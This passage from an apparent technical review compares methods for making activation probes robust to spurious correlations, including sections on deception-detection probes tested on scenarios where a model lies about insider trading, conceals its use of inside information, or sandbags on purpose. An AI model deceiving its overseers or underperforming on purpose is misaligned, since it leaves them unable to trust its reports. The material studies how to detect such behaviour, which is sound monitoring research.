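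Fomin used this formula only to explain the probe's decisions, not to change them. For 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, the adjustment changed which latents were among the 20 most influential. The latents that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. This difference follows almost automatically from the formula, which lowers the rank of latents with low retention. It doesn't show that the new explanations are more accurate, and Fomin leaves human evaluation of them to future work.

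The same adjustment could produce a more robust probe, with a score of

σ(b + Σⱼ rⱼwⱼzⱼ).

Testing this would require calculating retention without the test dataset, then comparing the adjusted probe with the original. If the adjustment lowered every score, the threshold would also have to be lowered. As with deletion, the adjustment could weaken a latent that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset.

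### Finding artefacts and removing them

Even if deleting unfamiliar artefacts gains little, latents may still be useful for finding them. In a post about their paper, Kantamneni and Engels describe tasks like this as the best current case for sparse autoencoders. They eventually found the same problems in their datasets with ordinary probes, but latents made this considerably easier because tools for browsing them already exist.

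They also expect the ordinary method to fail on some datasets. Full stops stood out among their dense probe's highest-scoring tokens because punctuation was among the strongest influences on the probe. An artefact that is only the second or third strongest influence might not appear among those tokens. They expect that a person would have a better chance of noticing it in a latent probe, which lists its inputs separately. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

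In an online discussion in 2025, Marks wrote that he wasn't sure interpretability helps people discover spurious correlations. He was impressed that, in the biographies experiment, a person who already knew about the gender bias could remove it without labelled data that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that he was less confident the method would work on harder problems because deleting gendered words had succeeded.

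One participant in the discussion doubted that people would often lack such data, since anyone willing to put substantial effort into interpreting latents could collect better examples instead. This objection is strongest once the artefact is known. Someone who learns that formatting instructions predict harmlessness can write harmful prompts with such instructions and harmless ones without them, then train on both.

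The objection is weaker when nobody yet knows what data to collect, which is when latents have been most useful in these experiments. Bricken and colleagues found the formatting instructions through latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues found the full stops the same way.

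## Other ways to make probes robust, compared with pruning

Pruning limits which features a probe can read. A researcher can also fit the probe on different examples, rescale or erase directions in the activations, or retrain the model that produces them. Some of these methods need labels for the artefact, while others can work even if nobody knows what it is.

### Refitting on balanced data

When the artefact is known, the most direct remedy is to refit the classifier on examples in which the artefact doesn't predict the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) call this Deep Feature Reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They take a network trained on biased data, discard its final linear layer and fit a new one on a small balanced set. The rest of the network doesn't change, so the new layer is effectively a probe.

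Balancing the set requires group labels, which give each example's class and spurious attribute. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every example from the smallest group and sample the same number from each of the others. They do this ten times, train on each balanced set, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had helped classify typical pictures. On MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

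Refitting works because the biased network has usually learned the intended features anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on mixed pictures was 38.4%, but it reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

If the intended features are missing from the layer, refitting can't restore them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They instead fitted the classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

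Refitting a probe on a language model means training it on balanced data, like the oracle in the biographies experiment. Pruning with retraining matched that oracle on Pythia, so its advantage is that it needs no balanced examples.

Balanced data corrects only the correlation it balances. Kirichenko and colleagues also made ImageNet classifiers rely less on backgrounds, but this barely helped on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, which they attribute to the shift having little to do with backgrounds. A probe whose latents don't transfer has a similar problem, since balancing the English texts would not make the living-room latent fire on French ones.

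### Removing raw coordinates

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, remove features without using group labels or an autoencoder. They work directly on the coordinates of the activation vector in a network's last layer, and use the network's mistakes to decide which to remove. For each coordinate i and class y, they calculate

δ = median of |xᵢ| over misclassified examples of y − median of |xᵢ| over correctly classified examples of y.

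If δ is positive for any class, they set the coordinate to zero. They then refit the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class.

For example, a network that relies on backgrounds tends to misclassify waterbirds on land. A coordinate that responds to land will be high for those birds and low for the waterbirds the network classifies correctly, so δ will be positive.

Refitting with balanced classes can improve accuracy by itself, so Zheng and colleagues also tested refitting without removing any coordinates. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour, and the spurious attribute is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of demographic groups.

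| Benchmark | Original network | Refit only | Coordinates removed and refit | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 9.5 points |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% | 29.2 points |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 8.7 points |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 0.9 points |

Removing coordinates clearly helped on the first three benchmarks. On CivilComments, nearly all the improvement came from balancing the classes.

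The method depends on held-out examples that the network gets wrong. When Zheng and colleagues looked for biased coordinates in the training data instead, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 42.0% on MultiNLI. This is probably because the network had memorised training examples, so it made fewer of the mistakes that would reveal a shortcut.

Held-out data without exceptions wouldn't help either, so NeuronTune can't replace pruning by interpretation on data like the biased biographies.

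Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why removal has to be complete. On CelebA, in a version that also used held-out data for refitting, removing the biased coordinates gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Multiplying them by 0.2 instead gave 71.5%, slightly worse than leaving them alone. A likely reason is that a refitted linear layer can undo the scaling by making its weights on those coordinates five times larger. Traces that pruning leaves in the reconstruction error pose the same problem, because refitting can amplify them.

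NeuronTune's results look much better than those for neurons in the biographies experiment, where deleting them slightly lowered accuracy on Gemma. This may be because Zheng and colleagues used networks already trained on the task, whose last-layer coordinates may separate the relevant features better than a general language model's neurons do. They also refitted the classifier after removing coordinates, whereas the biographies result for neurons involved no retraining.

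### Erasing a labelled attribute

If labels for the artefact are available, a researcher can remove that attribute from the activations without choosing neurons or latents. The best-known method, from *LEACE* (2023), calculates the required change directly. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), it guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess after erasure. For an attribute with two values, this is true exactly when the average activation vector is the same for both.

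LEACE meets this condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a two-valued attribute, it removes a single direction in the whitened coordinates described earlier. Unlike pruning, it erases linear traces of the attribute from every latent and from the reconstruction error, including traces that nobody found.

The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the erasure, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute. LEACE can also damage the information the probe needs if the attribute and the label are correlated.

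A small example shows how. Suppose the label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1, with both values equally common, and they agree on 90% of the training texts. The average of y × a is then 0.8. Let the activations have two coordinates:

x₁ = y + noise and x₂ = a + noise.

For a given value of a, the average activation vector is (0.8a, a). A score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the same average for both values of a only if 0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0. Apart from its scale, the only score that survives erasure is therefore

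x₁ − 0.8x₂ = y − 0.8a + noise.

After erasure, the score equals 0.2y plus noise when the attribute agrees with the label, and 1.8y plus noise when it disagrees. Erasure has therefore nearly eliminated the signal on typical texts, where the two agree, and strengthened it on the exceptions. Within each class, the score still depends on a, so the attribute is still detectable.

He and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the label and attribute are correlated, making the attribute undetectable to linear classifiers both overall and within each class also removes any linear signal for the label from the activations. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models. The attribute remained detectable within classes for all four models, and the loss of accuracy on the intended label was close to what their formula predicted.

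Pruning can do better in this example because, if a latent corresponds exactly to x₂, deleting it leaves x₁ intact. The difference is even greater when the attribute and label always agree, as they do in the biased biographies. The two genders then have the same average activations as the two professions, so erasing gender also erases all linear information about profession.

To reduce the damage, He and colleagues propose a variant that equalises the averages within each class instead of overall. In the example, it would remove exactly x₂. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute is a chest tube used to treat it. With the variant, linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost with LEACE, and the variant left at most slightly more information about the tube than LEACE did.

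However, this variant requires labels for both the task and the attribute, with all four combinations present. Someone with such data could also build a balanced training set. He and colleagues studied privacy, so their experiments don't measure how much erasure would help a probe on shifted data.

### Rescaling every direction

Whitening requires no information about the artefact. It rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which removes a penalised probe's bias toward high-variance directions.

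The main difficulty is estimating the variances. With few examples, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and dividing by a number close to zero greatly amplifies their noise. Holstege and colleagues found in simulations that plain whitening did badly when there were about as many noise coordinates as training examples, so they adjust the estimated variances before rescaling.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with using unprocessed activations, and by 23.6 points compared with standardization. Standardization rescales each raw coordinate but, unlike whitening, leaves the correlations between coordinates. It is a common step before fitting a logistic regression, but here it was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing.

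Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Negation may not be a high-variance feature, and it is sometimes real evidence of a contradiction, so removing the bias toward high-variance features might not help on MultiNLI.

Whitening also can't help if a probe relies on the artefact because the artefact predicts the labels more accurately, as full stops did in the complaints example. Rescaling the inputs doesn't change the predictions of logistic regression without a penalty, so whitening would have no effect there, whereas pruning the full-stop latent would help.

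Holstege and colleagues also combined whitening with other methods and found that it further improved Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds. Their version of the Waterbirds validation set had only 13 images in its smallest group, so each balanced sample contained 52 images. Whitening made no significant difference to Deep Feature Reweighting on the other two benchmarks, and it lowered NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. Whitening takes little enough compute to try in most cases, but someone with only biased data cannot directly check whether it has helped.

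### Choosing principal components by their descriptions

Pruning by description doesn't require an autoencoder either. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used principal components, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix in order of decreasing variance. They had a language model judge which components would be useful for detecting deception in new settings, then trained a probe on only those.

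The probes read activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data consisted of 231 responses from role-playing scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. There were three test sets:

- In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information.
- In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has hidden its use of inside information and has to say whether it used any.
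- In Sandbagging, the model has instructions to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

For each of the first 100 components, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated the component from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be on new deception data. Yoo and Skapars instructed it to give low scores to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in both of two runs.

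The table gives AUCs. The fourth column shows results for a search that used test-set labels to choose components but still fitted the probe's weights on the role-playing data. The last column shows results for probes trained on the test domain, with cross-validation.

| Test set | All activations | Chosen by the judge | Chosen using test labels | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
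| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The judge's choices closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided search on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging. On Insider Trading Confirm, the original probe already had an AUC of 0.874, and all the sensible selections gave similar results.

The gain on Insider Trading Report is far larger than the 0.024 that Kantamneni and colleagues obtained by pruning the living-room probe. Choosing directions by meaning can help only if some of them still work on the new data, which may be one reason for the difference. Probes trained on the test domains did well using only the same 100 components, whereas the living-room probe's latents carried little information about French sentences.

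The original probe's weights were a poor guide to which components would transfer. Probes that used only the components with the largest weights did about as well on the test sets as the original probe. On Sandbagging, a probe with weights learned from the role-playing data scored below chance even when it used the components that a probe trained on the test domain weighted most heavily. A component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both datasets but in opposite directions, which would explain this result.

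Whether the descriptions were responsible for the improvement is less clear. Yoo and Skapars compared the judge's 19 components with the 19 of highest variance and with the 81 that the judge rejected. The judge's selection did better than both on the two harder test sets. But they don't report a comparison with random sets of 19, which matters because the label-guided search mostly chose components of lower variance. A random set would also contain many of those and leave out most of the components the original probe relied on.

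The judge also rated components inconsistently, giving a 6 to one that contrasts denial with admission but a 3 and a 4 to two others with very similar descriptions. Three of the five components that the label-guided search had chosen for more than one test set received a 6. If 19 of the 100 components had received a 6 at random, at least three of those five would have received one about 5% of the time.

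Those five shared components are weak evidence of a common core of deception features. The search chose 13, 7 and 15 components for the three test sets, and random selections of those sizes would produce about four overlaps between pairs of sets. The selections for the two insider-trading sets had no components in common. Many different selections may work about equally well, or each kind of deception may need its own.

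The experiment gives stronger support for choosing directions by interpretation than the tests on latents with unknown artefacts do. However, it used only one model and one training set, and the gain was clear on one test set but small on another. A control with random components would show how much of the gain came from the judge.

### Varying the training data

Another approach is to change the training texts so that a suspected artefact no longer predicts the label. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was one example. A researcher can also add variety to the texts, as Kumar (2026) did in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* for probes that detect deception in Gemma 3 models.

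The original training data consisted of answers to factual questions. Half came from a model told to answer honestly and half from one told to answer falsely. Kumar added answers in four styles: pirate, formal, robotic and poetic. He then tested the probes on four styles that they hadn't seen, with these AUCs:

| Unseen style | 4B model, original data | 4B model, with added styles | 27B model, original data | 27B model, with added styles |
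|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The added styles closed about three quarters of the gap to a perfect score, mostly by improving results on Shakespearean and sarcastic answers. Kumar had to guess that style was a problem, but he didn't have to predict exactly how future texts would be written, because the benefit extended to new styles.

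Kumar also describes a much larger improvement for the 27B model, but far more of it came from changing the layer than from adding training data. In an earlier test at layer 27, the model's probe averaged only 0.485 over eight styles. At layer 34, which the probes in the table read, the probe trained on the original data already averaged 0.918 over the same styles. The added styles may still have helped indirectly, because they influenced the choice of layer.

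A high score on unseen styles doesn't prove that the probe detects deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to deceive. The probes in the original test flagged these as deceptive about as reliably as real lies. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the state of a model told to deceive, whether or not it does so. Detecting that state could still be useful for monitoring intent, but the signal could also be an artefact of the instructions.

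Adding styles can't remove such an artefact, because more varied data helps only with properties that vary, and the deceptive examples in every style come from a model told to lie.

### Deleting latents while training the model

The methods so far leave the language model unchanged. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues instead delete unwanted latents while fine-tuning the model (*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*). The model is then less likely to learn to rely on the concepts those latents represent, because they can't improve its answers during training.

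They tested this on a gender-bias task and on a task with two multiple-choice questions, where the model must learn to answer the intended one and ignore the other. They report that the method eliminated the spurious correlation in the gender task and succeeded in 12 of the 16 versions of the two-question task.

The second task is the more informative test, because deleting a few words can remove much of the gender information from a text. But the researchers built both tasks around an unwanted concept they knew about. Like pruning a probe, deleting latents during fine-tuning requires someone to recognise the unwanted latents. If the model is already in use, fine-tuning it also takes much more compute than refitting the probe, and may change the model's other behaviour.

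### Comparing the gains

Many of these figures can't be compared directly because some are gains in worst-group accuracy and others are gains in AUC. The two can differ by a factor of two for the same change, as in the complaints example. A weaker starting probe also leaves more room for improvement.

Even the three Waterbirds results have different baselines. Holstege and colleagues had already balanced the classes before testing whitening, so their gain of 13.5 points is more comparable to the 9.5 points NeuronTune gained from removing coordinates than to its total gain of 19.6 points. Holstege and colleagues also kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues note that methods in this field typically tune their settings on validation sets with many examples from the rare groups.

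The results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI also come from networks fine-tuned on the biased data, whereas most language-model probes use activations from a model that was never trained on the probe's labels. The methods could rank differently on these probes. A fair comparison would test all the methods on the same probe, with the same training examples and shifted test set.

| Method | Tested by | What it requires | Test | Gain |
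|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning latents by hand, then retraining | Marks and colleagues | Someone who can recognise irrelevant latents | Biographies, Pythia-70M | 64.6 points, worst group |
| Pruning latents with a language-model judge | Kantamneni and colleagues | The intended task and a description of the shift | "Living room" in French | 0.024 AUC |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Kirichenko and colleagues | Group labels for a small balanced set | Waterbirds; MultiNLI | 18.0; 8.8 points, worst group |
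| NeuronTune | Zheng and colleagues | Held-out mistakes that reveal the artefact | Waterbirds; MultiNLI | 9.5; 8.7 points, worst group, over refitting alone |
| Linear concept erasure | He and colleagues | Labels for the artefact | Facial attributes; chest X-rays | No test of robustness to shift |
| Whitening | Holstege and colleagues | No labels, but the artefact must have high variance | Waterbirds; MultiNLI | 13.5 points, worst group; no significant change |
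| Choosing principal components | Yoo and Skapars | The intended concept and a description of the training data | Insider Trading Report; Sandbagging | 0.175; 0.056 AUC |
| Adding styles to the training data | Kumar | A guess at what should vary | Unseen styles, 4B; 27B model | 0.063; 0.062 AUC |
| Deleting latents during fine-tuning | Casademunt and colleagues | Someone who can recognise unwanted latents | Two-question task | Success in 12 of 16 versions |
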